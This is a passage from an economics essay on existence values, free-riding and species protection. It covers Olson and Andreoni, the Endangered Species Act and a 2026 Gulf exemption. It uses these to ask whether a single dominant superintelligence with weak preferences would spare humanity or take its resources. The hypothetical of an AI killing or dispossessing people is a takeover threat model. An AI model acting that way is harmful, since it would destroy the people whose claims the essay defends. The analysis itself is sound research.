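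The compensation test is particularly unhelpful here because the starting assumption about rights decides the result, and the size of the agent's preference hardly matters. If the agent owns everything, people have nothing to offer it, so killing them passes the test whenever the agent would gain from it. If people have a right to their lives, the agent would have to offer them enough to give up those lives, and most people would refuse any amount.

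The three views on aggregation give a clearer answer. For Scanlon, each person's claim to go on living is much stronger than the agent's claim to a tiny amount of extra resources. Voorhoeve's test would probably exclude the agent's claim, because somebody with $170 billion could not defend letting a stranger die to keep $170, a billionth of that fortune. Norcross would add up all the gains and losses, and eight billion deaths are a very large loss. But a purely additive view must allow that some agent could gain even more from the extra energy than those people would lose.

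None of these arguments depends on whether the agent likes having people around. People's claims would be equally strong whether a thousand other agents wanted humanity to survive or none did. The owl's position is less clear, because those who doubt that a species can have claims of its own have to base much of the case for saving it on the fact that people value it.

A decision made by many people can also be supported by the procedure they used to make it. If two million households vote to close the forest, the logger has a vote too, and he can campaign against the closure or go to court. A lone agent's decision lacks this support, even if it is kind.

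### Was the sum ever the real reason?

Defenders of species might object that people don't save an owl to make two million households each feel $3 better off. Some past decisions support them. Congress chose to restore the Elwha before anyone had surveyed households about it, and in TVA v. Hill (1978) the Supreme Court blocked a nearly finished dam to protect a small fish, without weighing the costs. Even Posner and Sunstein, who want agencies to count moral values, agree that the main reason to protect those values is not to prevent losses to the people who hold them.

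Citing the sum to justify protection is also somewhat circular. Many households would pay because they think the owl ought to survive, so their willingness to pay can't make that true. This problem doesn't arise for people who simply enjoy knowing that owls exist, because their enjoyment belongs in the sum like any other benefit. The surveys don't separate the two groups well, so it is hard to say how much of a total like the $6 million would remain without the moral judgements.

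If the reply is right even for most of that money, we can't use the comparison with a dominant agent to decide whether sparing humanity would be justified, and we don't need to, because people's own claims already settle that. The comparison can still help explain how the powerful come to protect the powerless. But in that case the human record mainly shows what people do when they believe extinction is wrong, and it is much weaker evidence about an agent that has no such belief and only finds people mildly interesting.

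## Why do the holders not pay unprompted, and how does law make up for it?

People who sincerely want a species to survive may still give nothing towards saving it. Suppose 100 million households each value a species' survival at $15, and protecting the species costs $200 million. Together they value its survival at $1.5 billion, so the project passes the Samuelson condition, and an equal share of the cost is $2 per household. But if a charity asks each household for $2, it may collect far less than it needs.

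### What one gift changes

A household's $2 gift changes the outcome only if the other households' gifts fall short of the $200 million target by $2 or less. If they fall further short, the charity misses its target with or without the gift, and if they reach the target, the species is safe anyway. For the gift to be worth $2 to the household, the chance that it changes the outcome would have to be about 13%. If the others' total is equally likely to fall anywhere between $100 million and $300 million, that chance is one in 100 million, and the household would be paying $2 for an expected benefit of 0.000015 cents.

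The answer is the same if there is no target and every dollar makes the species slightly safer. Two dollars then buys a hundred-millionth of the protection, which is worth a hundred-millionth of $15 to the household that pays and the same to every other household. The gift produces $15 of benefit in total, seven and a half times its cost, but almost all of that goes to other people. If every household therefore keeps its $2, together they save $200 million and lose protection they valued at $1.5 billion.

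The charity could promise refunds if it misses the target. A household would then no longer risk paying for a failure, but it could still give nothing and hope that the others would reach the target. So a weak response to an appeal is a poor measure of how much people value the species.

### Why large groups do worse

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group won't organise to pursue a common interest unless somebody compels them or offers them something else for joining in. Many political scientists had assumed that the common interest was enough. In a small group, one member may gain enough to make paying for everything alone worthwhile. Members can also see who has stopped paying and refuse to cover their share, whereas nobody would notice if one household in 100 million withheld its $2.

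Olson called the extra rewards for joining "selective incentives" because only members receive them. A conservation society might spend part of each subscription on a magazine and guided walks, and the rest on lobbying to protect a species. Some people would join only for the magazine, but their subscriptions would still benefit the species.

His theory also implies that a few parties with a lot at stake will organise more easily than many parties with a little at stake. If protecting the species would cost five timber companies $40 million each, the total is the same $200 million as before, but each company has an obvious reason to hire a lawyer. The households together have seven and a half times as much at stake, but they may send no one to represent them.

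In *Privately Provided Public Goods in a Large Economy*, James Andreoni (1988) considered people who do give voluntarily, but who care only about the size of the total, not who paid. Suppose Ann would give to an otter fund until it reached $1,000, Ben until it reached $600 and Carla until it reached $300. Once Ann has brought the fund to $1,000, Ben and Carla have no reason to give. A larger town probably has somebody keener than Ann, and then she gives nothing either. As the population grows in Andreoni's model, the share of people who give shrinks towards zero, and only those most inclined to give still do so (the richest, if everyone has the same tastes). The total they give levels off, even as more people benefit from it.

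Andreoni did not think people behave this way. Much of the population gives to charities such as the Red Cross and the Salvation Army, so he concluded that donors must also get something from the act of giving, which he later called a warm glow. A household that enjoys giving $2 will give it whatever the others do. This helps the charity, but the household's enjoyment has little to do with what the species needs, and the gifts may total far less than $200 million.

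### When a higher value makes a species less safe

Jan Tore Solstad's chapter *Existence value and the extermination race* found that these problems can get worse as people come to value a species more. A simplified, invented example shows one way this can happen.

Two countries each have a herd of the same wild cattle. One $10 million reserve, in either country, would save the species. Either country could instead kill off its herd for $2 million.

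Suppose first that each country values the species at $6 million. Neither would build a reserve alone, but they can share one for $5 million each and both come out $1 million ahead. If one killed its herd, the other would not carry on alone and the species would be lost, so neither country can gain by dropping out and the cattle are safe.

If each country values the species at $11 million, either would pay for the whole reserve if it had to, and both know this. A country that kills its own herd leaves its neighbour with the last cattle and the full bill, and ends up $9 million ahead, compared with $6 million from sharing the bill. Merely refusing to pay might not work as well, since the neighbour could also refuse and wait. But if both countries kill their herds in the same season, the species goes extinct.

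If they can watch each other, one will probably kill its herd first and the other will then keep its own. If they must decide without knowing each other's choice, and both use the same strategy, each will kill its herd with the probability that makes killing and keeping equally attractive. The last column of the table gives the resulting chance of extinction.

| Value to each country | Gain from sharing a reserve | Gain from killing its herd while the other keeps its own | Chance that both kill their herds |
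|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | $1 million | −$2 million | 0% |
| $11 million | $6 million | $9 million | 25% |
| $15 million | $10 million | $13 million | 9% |

The danger begins once the value is high enough that one country would pay alone. It then falls as the value rises further, because both countries have more to lose from a mistake. The example assumes that the two countries cannot make a binding agreement. If a court could make each pay $5 million, a higher value would do no harm.

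### How a weak preference becomes binding

A tax changes a household's decision. When a household votes on a $2 tax that everybody must pay, it compares $2 with the $15 the species is worth to it, because it will either pay the tax and get the species or keep its money and lose the species. One vote in 100 million is no more likely to be decisive than one gift, but casting a yes vote costs no more than casting a no vote. People can therefore vote for something they would not have paid for on their own.

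American households usually leave votes on protecting species to their elected representatives. In 1973 the Senate passed its version of the Endangered Species Act by 92 votes to 0, and the House approved the final text by 355 to 4. President Nixon signed it that December, amid national concern about pollution and the decline of native species, according to National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026). Few members of Congress can have foreseen all of the costs. The Act initially covered close to 100 species, and the endangered list now includes more than a thousand animals and over 760 plants. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, estimates that the Act has prevented almost 300 extinctions.

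The Act has two main prohibitions. Section 9 forbids anyone to "take" an endangered animal, which includes killing, trapping and harming it. Section 7 requires federal agencies to make sure that anything they carry out, fund or authorise is not likely to jeopardise a listed species or damage habitat the government has designated as critical to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains the process. An agency whose project may affect a listed species consults the Fish and Wildlife Service or the National Marine Fisheries Service. If the project is likely to do harm, the service writes a biological opinion. If the service finds that the project is likely to jeopardise the species, it must look for alternatives that would not.

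Taxes pay for the officials who do this work, but much of the cost falls on whoever wants to use the land or water. That cost can produce a small version of the extermination race. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied private forests in North Carolina, where the presence of red-cockaded woodpeckers can stop an owner from logging. Owners with woodpeckers nearby were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, evidently to get rid of the habitat before a protected bird could move in.

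The Act also lets private citizens enforce it. Anyone with a sufficient stake can sue an agency that breaks the law, and the court can order the government to pay the winner's legal fees. Citizens can also sue private parties for taking a protected animal, whatever federal agencies decide, according to the National Law Review.

This greatly reduces how much holders have to raise. If a lawsuit costs $250,000, five thousand people giving $50 each can pay for it, and the other 99,995,000 households can go on free-riding. In Andreoni's model, only the keenest people give, but under the Act a few of them may be enough, because Congress has already ordered the species' protection and they only have to make the government comply.

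### The snail darter

In the best-known case, TVA v. Hill (1978), a law student named Hiram Hill and others sued the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, over the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. A zoologist had discovered the fish in the Little Tennessee River in 1973, and the Authority's Tellico Dam would have destroyed its habitat there. The dam was more than 80% complete, and Congress had fully funded it, as Mondaq notes, but the Supreme Court stopped it by six votes to three. The Court held that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that many people would think the wasted millions outweighed the loss of the fish, but he found nothing in the Endangered Species Act that allowed a court to make that comparison.

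Hardly anyone had heard of the snail darter before the lawsuit, so a survey might well have found that its total existence value was less than the cost of abandoning the dam. The plaintiffs did not need to show otherwise, because the Court read the Act as protecting every listed species equally. The Act therefore went further than adding up weak preferences and acting on the total.

Within five months, Congress restored some weighing of costs by creating the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of senior officials that could exempt a project even if a species would die out as a result. This power earned it the nickname "the God Squad". The committee considered Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused an exemption because its members did not think the dam was worth finishing. Later that year, Congress exempted the dam through a clause attached to a spending bill, and the Authority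 flooded the valley.

The fish survived. Biologists had moved some to another river before the valley flooded, and other biologists later found more populations elsewhere. The Fish and Wildlife Service took the snail darter off the list in 2022. The people who sued lost the river, even though they had won before the Supreme Court and the committee had refused an exemption. But they had delayed the dam long enough for other people to look for alternatives.

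### Which species benefit

A species gets most of this protection only after one of the two services lists it. Congress told the services to decide on scientific grounds, but organised groups can still affect the timing. *Waiting to Be Protected under the Endangered Species Act* (Ando 1999) examines how long candidate species waited at different stages of the process, and finds that public opposition could lengthen the wait substantially and support could shorten it. An opponent who can't stop a listing may therefore gain a few more years of logging or building, during which the species can decline further.

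Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman (1996), in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, studied which species the government protected and how much it spent on them. A species' size and whether people regard it as a higher form of life explained the spending better than scientific considerations such as its risk of extinction. If anything, less endangered species tended to get more money.

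Someone who thinks governments should follow the public's existence values can defend part of this pattern, since people probably do care more about an eagle than about a cave beetle. The pattern is harder to defend for someone who thinks each extinction is wrong in itself. A few people may care deeply about a beetle's existence, but if they are too few to form an organisation, its protection depends on the law being applied evenly.

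### The Gulf exemption of March 2026

Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf of Mexico, where the National Marine Fisheries Service estimated in 2022 that 51 were left. Ships can strike and kill them, and the air guns that companies use to search for oil can interfere with their navigation and communication. A federal study cited in Nilsen's *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf* (2026) found that the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed about 17% of them, while KIOS's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (2026) reports that the spill reduced the population by up to 22%. According to KIOS, scientists have warned that losing even one more whale could tip the species towards extinction.

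Environmental groups had already gone to court on the whale's behalf to challenge the Fisheries Service's 2020 biological opinion on Gulf drilling. In August 2024 a federal court in Maryland threw the opinion out, partly because the agency had underestimated the risk of another big spill. Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision* reports that the court delayed its ruling's effect so that drilling could continue while the agency wrote a new opinion. The agency finished it in May 2025, finding that without precautions the industry's activities could jeopardise the whale's survival and requiring measures to stop ships from hitting whales. The groups thought this was still too little and sued again the same day.

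On 13 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, told the committee's chairman that national security required an exemption for all oil and gas activities under the federal offshore programme in the Gulf. Under section 7(j) of the Act, the committee "shall grant an exemption" when the secretary of defense makes such a finding. Nobody had used this provision before.

Hegseth's main concern was the lawsuits. According to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, he argued that a court might throw out the new opinion as well, which would halt production and harm military readiness. He acknowledged that the industry faced no such halt at the time but wanted to remove the threat in advance. At the committee's meeting, he also pointed to the war with Iran, which had closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut off about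 a fifth of the world's oil supply.

This concern had some basis, since a court had already thrown out one opinion, and the Justice Department says the exemption protects 15% of the nation's oil production. But that court had taken care to avoid a halt. In Biz New Orleans' *Louisiana Wildlife Federation Joins Lawsuit Against Endangered Species Committee*, conservation groups say that concern for listed species has never stopped drilling or production in the Gulf, where output is at record levels. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the operators had not asked for an exemption.

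The Center for Biological Diversity sued on 18 March to prevent the meeting. Judge Rudolph Contreras refused to stop it, as Newsday reported, and on 31 March the committee voted unanimously for the exemption.

The usual procedure would have been much slower. An agency, a state governor or a company applies after consultation has ended. The committee, on which each affected state has a representative alongside the six federal officials, must then find that the project has no reasonable alternative and that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action. It must also order measures to limit the damage. In the order signed by six federal officials (Federal Register, *Endangered Species Committee*, 2026), the committee concluded that the usual application requirements and standards did not apply to a national-security finding. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Act is unclear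 on whether the full procedure applies in such a case.

The committee therefore never had to ask what the whale was worth to anybody. If 100 million households valued its recovery at the amounts found in surveys about other endangered whales, the total would be $6.5 billion to $9 billion a year. The relevant comparison was with the cost of slower ships, interrupted surveys and legal uncertainty, not with the value of all the Gulf's oil, since companies were already producing it under the whale protections. The whale's recovery might well have been worth more than that cost, even if people would pay only a small part of what they say.

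Under the exemption, federal agencies no longer have to ensure that Gulf oil and gas activities won't jeopardise a listed species, and killing protected animals during those activities no longer breaks the Act. Neil Jacobs, who voted as head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, said the activities already included measures to protect the whale. The order keeps those measures. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program doubts that anyone could enforce them under the Act, since the activities are exempt from it.

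The exemption covers existing leases and any that the government issues through 2029. A lease can run for 40 years, so some activities may remain exempt until the late 2060s. Earthjustice, which represents some of the groups that sued, says the decision could affect at least 20 endangered and threatened species.

### What happened to the lawsuits

Three environmental lawsuits against the exemption went to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that Hegseth's finding had no rational basis, that the committee had skipped required steps, and that the exemption was too broad.

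The court never ruled on those arguments. On 16 November 2026 it dismissed one case, holding that Congress had reserved challenges to the committee's exemptions for the appeals courts (dpa-AFX, *Court Dismisses Challenge To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling*, 2026). It dismissed the other two within eight days (dpa-AFX, *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling*, 2026). The Maryland court had already dismissed the groups' challenge to the 2025 opinion in June, because the exemption had left nothing to decide.

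Environmental groups had also filed petitions in the appeals court in Washington, while oil and gas interests filed their own petitions. A judicial panel combined the appeals, and in its *Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration of Consolidation Order* it rejected the groups' request to reverse that decision. The cases went to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The environmental groups then withdrew their petitions.

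The law firm Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reports that, as of 1 December, oil and gas interests were the only challengers left in the Fifth Circuit. The court will hear argument on 6 January 2027 on whether the committee may attach protective measures to an exemption at all. If the industry wins, the whale could lose the measures that the order preserved.

The environmental groups have 60 days from each dismissal to appeal. But the Act gives challengers only 90 days from an exemption to go to an appeals court, and that period ended in June. If the district court is right that the cases belonged in an appeals court, the groups may have lost their chance to have any court examine Hegseth's reasons.

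### The rule changes of September 2026

The exemption applies only to the Gulf, but a change to the rules on habitat affects the whole country. The Fish and Wildlife Service had long defined "harm" to include serious damage to habitat that actually kills or injures wildlife, for instance by preventing it from breeding or feeding. So a logging company could break the law by felling trees where a protected owl nested, even if it did not mean to hurt the owl. The two services removed this definition in a final rule in the Federal Register (2026), which took effect on 14 September.

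The same day, the Fish and Wildlife Service issued a memo on what counts as taking an animal. Mondaq's *Rescission Of The “Harm” Rule* says the memo limits the term to deliberate acts directed at a particular living animal. Changing habitat that no animal currently occupies never counts, even if it eventually harms the species. Justice Antonin Scalia proposed this reading in a 1995 dissent.

The Department of the Interior (2026) says the change restores the Act's original meaning and ends years of federal overreach. Federal agencies must still avoid jeopardising listed species and damaging their critical habitat. But Mondaq's *Recent Endangered Species Act Rule Deletes Regulatory Definitions Of "Harm"* reports that the services don't see this duty as a way to bring the same activities back under the ban on taking. A private landowner who needs no federal permit or funding may now be free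 to clear habitat that the old definition protected.

Seven lawsuits were pending soon after the rule took effect. Tribes and conservation groups had brought some of them, and 21 state attorneys general had joined in another. Former agency directors from both parties also signed a letter condemning the administration's cuts to habitat protection (Price, 2026, *Pushback Mounts Against Trump’s Attacks on the Endangered Species Act*).

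### What a coalition adds to the money

The groups in these cases raised only a tiny part of the cost of buying out an oil company or a power authority, but they could make someone else reconsider the decision.

Lawsuits can gain a lot of time. Conservation groups began a case in 2001 over salmon and the Columbia River dams, and it is still going. They settled with the government in 2023, and the Trump administration withdrew from the agreement in June 2025. A coalition of groups, tribes and two states went back to court and won an injunction the following February (Merrill, *Trump renews battle over salmon, dams in Columbia River basin*). The government is trying to overturn the injunction. A later victory would be useless if the fish died out in the meantime, though a delay doesn't guarantee that they will recover.

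Courts also continue to rule against the government on other species questions. On the day of the Gulf vote, the Center for Biological Diversity announced that a federal court had overturned four provisions of the government's 2019 rules (*Court Overturns Trump Administration Regulations That Weakened Endangered Species Act*, 2026). In November, a judge in Hawaii cancelled a proposed sale of seabed mining leases covering 31 million acres off American Samoa because the Fisheries Service had reviewed only the preliminary surveys (Owens, *Judge Voids American Samoa Mining Deal Over ESA Review*, 2026).

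The effect of publicity is harder to measure. In April 2026 a House bill to rewrite the Act failed to attract enough support for a vote. The outcry over the Gulf three weeks earlier may have contributed, but members could have had other reasons for opposing the bill. Holders at least learn from publicity that a decision is coming, so they can object. The committee gave the households that valued Rice's whale about two weeks' notice of the exemption.

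Opponents of a decision can also try again under a different government. The Biden administration reversed many of the first Trump administration's rules, and the second Trump administration has been restoring them. A court overturned one of the committee's two earlier exemptions, which had allowed logging in northern spotted owl habitat. Such reversals can help either side, but they can help a species only if it has survived until then.

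In the Gulf, the coalition's success in court contributed to its defeat, because the threat of another successful lawsuit was Hegseth's main reason for the exemption. Once he had made his finding, the statute required the committee to grant it. The groups could still sue, but they had found no court willing to hear their objections by the time they withdrew their appeals. Most of a coalition's methods work only if the decision-maker has to obey a judge, answer to a legislature or eventually leave office. Hegseth is subject to all three constraints, yet one provision of the Act still let his judgement override protections that Congress had passed almost unanimously in 1973.

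## What changes in the arithmetic when one agent holds all the resources?

Suppose a million households each have $60,000 and would each spend a ten-thousandth of it, or $6, to save a marsh bird. Together they would spend $6 million. If one person owned the whole $60 billion and would spend the same ten-thousandth, she would also spend $6 million. (The numbers here and in the examples that follow are only illustrations.)

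An agent's budget share is the fraction of its resources that it would actually spend on a given aim. If N people each have wealth w and budget share s, they spend sNw in total. One agent with wealth W = Nw and the same budget share spends sW, which is the same amount. So concentrating the resources in one agent doesn't by itself reduce spending on the aim.

The sole owner even has a small advantage, because she pays with her own money and doesn't have to raise taxes. With Loomis's allowance for the cost of raising taxes, at the earlier $1.25 per dollar raised, households have to value a $6 million reserve at $7.5 million or more to justify it. The owner only has to value it at $6 million.

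This comparison assumes that the households pay as much as they would be willing to pay, and that the owner, who is a million times richer than any of them, has the same budget share as they do. Relaxing the first assumption makes the single owner look better than the households, while relaxing the second can make her look much worse.

### Nobody to free-ride on

Without a law that makes them pay, the households would spend far less than $6 million. Suppose each one wants the bird's fund to equal about a ten-thousandth of what it keeps for itself, and doesn't care who pays. Once the fund reaches $6, no household wants to add more, so a million households with $60 billion between them would give about $6 in total. A sole owner of the $60 billion with the same wish would give $6 million, because no one else can pay.

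Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain by supplying the good even at its full cost. If the whole group values the good at V and it costs C, some member's share of the value must exceed C/V. In the earlier example of 100 million households, C/V was about 13%, and each household held only a hundred-millionth of the value. An agent that holds all of the value has a share of 100%, so it supplies the good whenever V is greater than C. This is also the test for efficiency, except that V now includes only the agent's own valuation.

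Privileged groups still tend to supply too little, for reasons that don't apply to a sole owner. A landowner who holds 40% of the value of a reserve will stop enlarging it when the next acre costs more than his 40% of the benefit, even if his neighbours' 60% would have covered the difference. He might also refuse to pay at all because he wrongly expects someone else to. And if several members try to share the cost, they have to find each other, bargain and run an organisation, all of which takes money.

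A million equal households and one owner are two extremes, with many possible distributions of wealth between them. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) worked out how voluntary giving changes as wealth moves from one person to another. They found that a small transfer between two people who both give leaves the total given unchanged. A larger transfer can change who gives, and then the total changes too.

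Suppose two neighbours own $100,000 between them. Each wants the fund for a marsh to be half as large as the amount she keeps for herself, and decides how much to give based on what the other gives.

| Richer neighbour's wealth | Poorer neighbour's wealth | Richer one gives | Poorer one gives | Marsh fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $55,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
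| $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| $80,000 | $20,000 | $26,667 | $0 | $26,667 |
| $100,000 | $0 | $33,333 | $0 | $33,333 |

When $5,000 moves from one of two equal neighbours to the other, the first gives $5,000 less and the second gives $5,000 more. Both still keep $40,000 for themselves, so neither is better or worse off.

Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the work that followed, prove this with one equation. Let G be the size of the fund and γ the number of people who give. Let ζᵢ⁻¹(G) be how rich person i would have to be, counting other people's gifts as part of her own wealth, to choose a fund of exactly G. Adding up the givers' budgets yields

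w₁ + w₂ + … + w_γ + (γ − 1)G = ζ₁⁻¹(G) + ζ₂⁻¹(G) + … + ζ_γ⁻¹(G).

The givers' wealth appears in the equation only as a total, so dividing it differently among them can't change G. Each of the two neighbours would choose a fund of G if she had 3G, so the equation becomes $100,000 + G = 6G, and G is $20,000.

The equation stops applying once the poorer neighbour has less than $40,000 and gives nothing. From then on, every dollar that moves to the richer neighbour adds 33 cents to the fund, which reaches $33,333 when one neighbour owns everything. The Samuelson condition requires the same amount for two people with these tastes, and two equally wealthy neighbours would choose it if they could vote for a tax on both of them. Sole ownership therefore raises as much for the marsh as a binding tax would, but the neighbour who owns nothing is much worse off.

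Transfers to a richer person can sometimes benefit everyone. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Sandler in which only one person contributes to a public good. If each of the others gives her a dollar, she spends part of the money on the public good. Everyone gains if the extra spending is worth more than a dollar to each person who paid, which is more likely when more people pay. But the result depends on how much of the money she passes on. If a million people each give a dollar to the owner, and she spends a ten-thousandth of her budget on the marsh, the marsh gets $100 and she keeps $999,900.

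Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov (2007) study a related problem in *Wealth inequality and collective action*, for shared goods such as irrigation, which makes a person's own land more productive. They also treat contributors and non-contributors separately, and look for the degree of inequality that gives the largest joint surplus. So economists don't assume that equality is always best for a public good.

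There is some evidence that real people behave this way, at least in total. Chan, Mestelman and colleagues (1996) tested the 1986 model in a laboratory in *The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Income Distributions*. As the model predicts, groups provided more of the public good when their incomes were more unequal. But individuals did not give the amounts it predicted, so it is risky to use the model to predict what one particular rich person, such as a sole owner, will do.

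The sole owner's good results in these models also depend on assuming that she wants the marsh as much as her neighbour did. The person who ends up with the money might have no interest in the marsh.

### Three ways of caring slightly

Whether an agent's slight concern for a species leads to any spending depends on the form of that concern. Suppose the agent has wealth W, keeps x for its other aims, and spends g on the species, which costs c to save. The agent gives the species a weight of e, a small positive number.

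**A fixed budget share.** Suppose the agent maximises

u = (1 − e) ln x + e ln g.

If the agent moves a dollar from other spending (x) to the species (g), it loses (1 − e)/x in utility and gains e/g. These are equal when g = eW, so the agent always spends the fraction e of its wealth W on the species. The species survives if eW is at least c, the cost of saving it, or equivalently if e is at least c/W.

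This agent is unusually reliable because the logarithm makes spending nothing infinitely bad, so it always spends something on the species. It also spends the same amount whether or not the money achieves anything. If e is a millionth and the cost share is a billionth, it spends a thousand times what survival requires. If the cost share is a thousandth, it still spends a millionth, even though that can't save the species.

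**A weight on an all-or-nothing outcome.** Survival is usually a yes-or-no matter, so it may be more realistic to write

u = (1 − e)(x/W) + eS,

where S is 1 if the species survives and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent pays c, it gets (1 − e)(W − c)/W + e. If it keeps the money, it gets 1 − e. Paying is at least as good when

e/(1 − e) ≥ c/W.

For a small e, the left-hand side is almost exactly e, so the threshold is nearly the same as for a fixed budget share. The spending differs because this agent pays either exactly c or nothing. It also has a reason to look for the cheapest arrangement that still counts as survival, which may leave the species with much less than it has now.

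**A low rate of exchange.** Finally, suppose that the agent treats money spent on the species as a perfect substitute for money spent on anything else, only a worse one:

u = x + ag, where a is less than 1.

For every dollar the agent moves to the species, it loses 1 and gains a. It therefore spends nothing on the species, whether it has $60,000 or a galaxy, even if a is as high as 0.99. Like the shopper who buys only peaches, it has no weak preference as defined earlier, though people might say it cares a little about the species.

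Christiano's argument needs one of the first two forms, in which an agent acts on its preference if doing so takes a small enough share of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares have something like the third in mind when they say that an AI would find another use for the 800 gigawatts. According to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, whether Bernard Arnault spends the $77 depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his having $170 billion. That is true of an agent with a low rate of exchange. But an agent willing to spend up to a billionth of its budget would pay up to $170 if it had Arnault's fortune, and less than a hundredth of a cent if it had a household's $60,000.

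### When merging the holders loses part of the sum

The three forms also give different results when one owner with the same tastes replaces a million households. In the table, *e* is 0.0001, and the households can pass a tax that binds all of them. The third row also uses the all-or-nothing form, but the agent divides *x* by a fixed $60,000 instead of by its own wealth, so it judges a sacrifice in dollars rather than as a share of its wealth. In the last row, *a* is 0.001.

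| Form of the preference | A million households with $60,000 each | One owner with $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget share | $6 million | $6 million |
| All-or-nothing, sacrifice judged as a share of wealth | Up to $6 million | Up to $6 million |
| All-or-nothing, sacrifice judged in dollars | Up to $6 million | Up to $6 |
| Low rate of exchange | As much as the tax allows | $0 |

The last row is correct even though no household with a low rate of exchange would give anything by itself, because a tax lets each household trade one dollar of its own for a million dollars of protection. At a rate of a thousandth, that protection is worth $1,000 to the household, so it votes for the tax. In the Samuelson condition, each household values another dollar of protection at a tenth of a cent, and a million such values add up to $1,000. With a sole owner who has the same rate, the sum is only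 a tenth of a cent because it includes no one else's value.

The sum stays the same after the merger only if the owner's willingness to pay grows in proportion to her wealth. In the first two rows it does, and her single valuation equals the sum of the million it replaces. In the other two rows her willingness to pay doesn't change, so having a single holder removes 999,999 of the million terms, even if she cares exactly as much as everybody else did.

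Rich people's charitable giving is a rough guide to which rows are realistic. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, this would bring them $800 billion a year, of which they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. The essay also says that the share people give has very little to do with how rich they are, and that in rich countries richer people may even give a smaller share. Their giving therefore looks more like a fixed share of their budget than a fixed number of dollars. But these figures cover all charity together. A billionaire who gives away 6% of his income could easily give nothing to protect a particular fish, while a million households are more likely to include a few people who like it.

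Forethought discusses a more hopeful possibility at length. People usually get less and less out of spending more on themselves, while their concern for others may fade more slowly as they spend on it. If so, a very rich person with even a weak concern for others would spend nearly everything on it. For example, suppose an agent maximises ln x + g/1,000,000,000, where x is the number of dollars it keeps and g is the number it gives away. It keeps the first billion dollars and gives away the rest, so it would give away $59 billion if it had $60 billion, but nothing if it had $60,000.

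Forethought doesn't think this argument is strong enough to show that most resources will go to good causes. The aim that lasts longest might be a selfish one, such as owning more galaxies or building more shrines to oneself. The argument also supports a species' survival less than it supports some other aims. Once the species is safe, further spending doesn't help it survive, so an agent that only wants it to survive has no reason to spend the rest of its budget on that aim. The species needs the agent to put the small amount required for its survival ahead of acquiring the last galaxy, which the all-or-nothing form already describes.

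### One draw instead of a million

So far we have assumed that the sole owner wants what the average household wants. But people differ, and a superintelligence might have any of a wide range of preferences. Suppose a tenth of all possible owners would spend a millionth of their wealth to save a species, and the rest would spend nothing.

If a million such holders have equal wealth and independent tastes, and they pool what each would spend, about 100,000 of them pay. 95% of the time, the number will be between about 99,400 and 100,600, so the pool receives almost exactly one ten-millionth of all the wealth. If instead a single holder owns everything and is in effect drawn at random from the same population, the species has a 10% chance of getting one millionth of all the wealth, and otherwise gets nothing.

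Average spending is one ten-millionth of all resources in both cases, but the species' chances can be very different. Suppose saving it takes 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of all resources, which is the fraction of the Sun's light that Earth intercepts according to Yudkowsky. The pool holds about 220 times that, so the species is almost certain to survive, whereas its chance with a single holder is 10%. If saving it instead takes 5 × 10⁻⁷ of all resources, the pool holds only a fifth of what is needed and the species has no real chance, but a single holder still saves it 10% of the time.

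The next table gives the chance of survival for various numbers of equal, independent holders who pool what they would spend.

| Number of holders | Cost share 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Cost share 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.2% |
| 44 | 99% | Less than one in a billion |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 100% | Practically 0% |

Many holders can save the species if their average spending covers the cost, whereas a single holder must care enough to cover it alone. Many holders are therefore better for the species when the cost is below a ten-millionth of total resources, and a single holder is better when it is between a ten-millionth and a millionth. Nobody in this population would pay more than a millionth.

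Concentrated wealth helps with expensive projects because a single holder who cares about a project can put all the wealth toward it. A king who loves deer can set aside a whole forest, but if only a scattered tenth of his subjects love deer, they could never afford to buy one. However, people who expect a superintelligence to spare humanity usually stress how few resources that would take. If they are right, sparing humanity is the kind of project whose odds fall most when one agent holds everything.

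Far fewer than a million holders are enough to remove most of that harm. At the low cost share, any one willing holder among 44 could pay the entire bill, so the species dies only if all 44 are indifferent, which happens about 1% of the time. The holders remain a privileged group, in which one willing holder can pay alone, until there are roughly 2,200 of them. With a million holders, 454 willing ones would again have to form a coalition to pay.

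The example also depends on the pool collecting what each holder would spend. If the million holders instead voted on a tax to save the species, 900,000 of them would have no reason to support it, and the species would get nothing, however cheap it was to save. Forethought warns that majorities may even ban things that minorities value highly but the majority doesn't much value.

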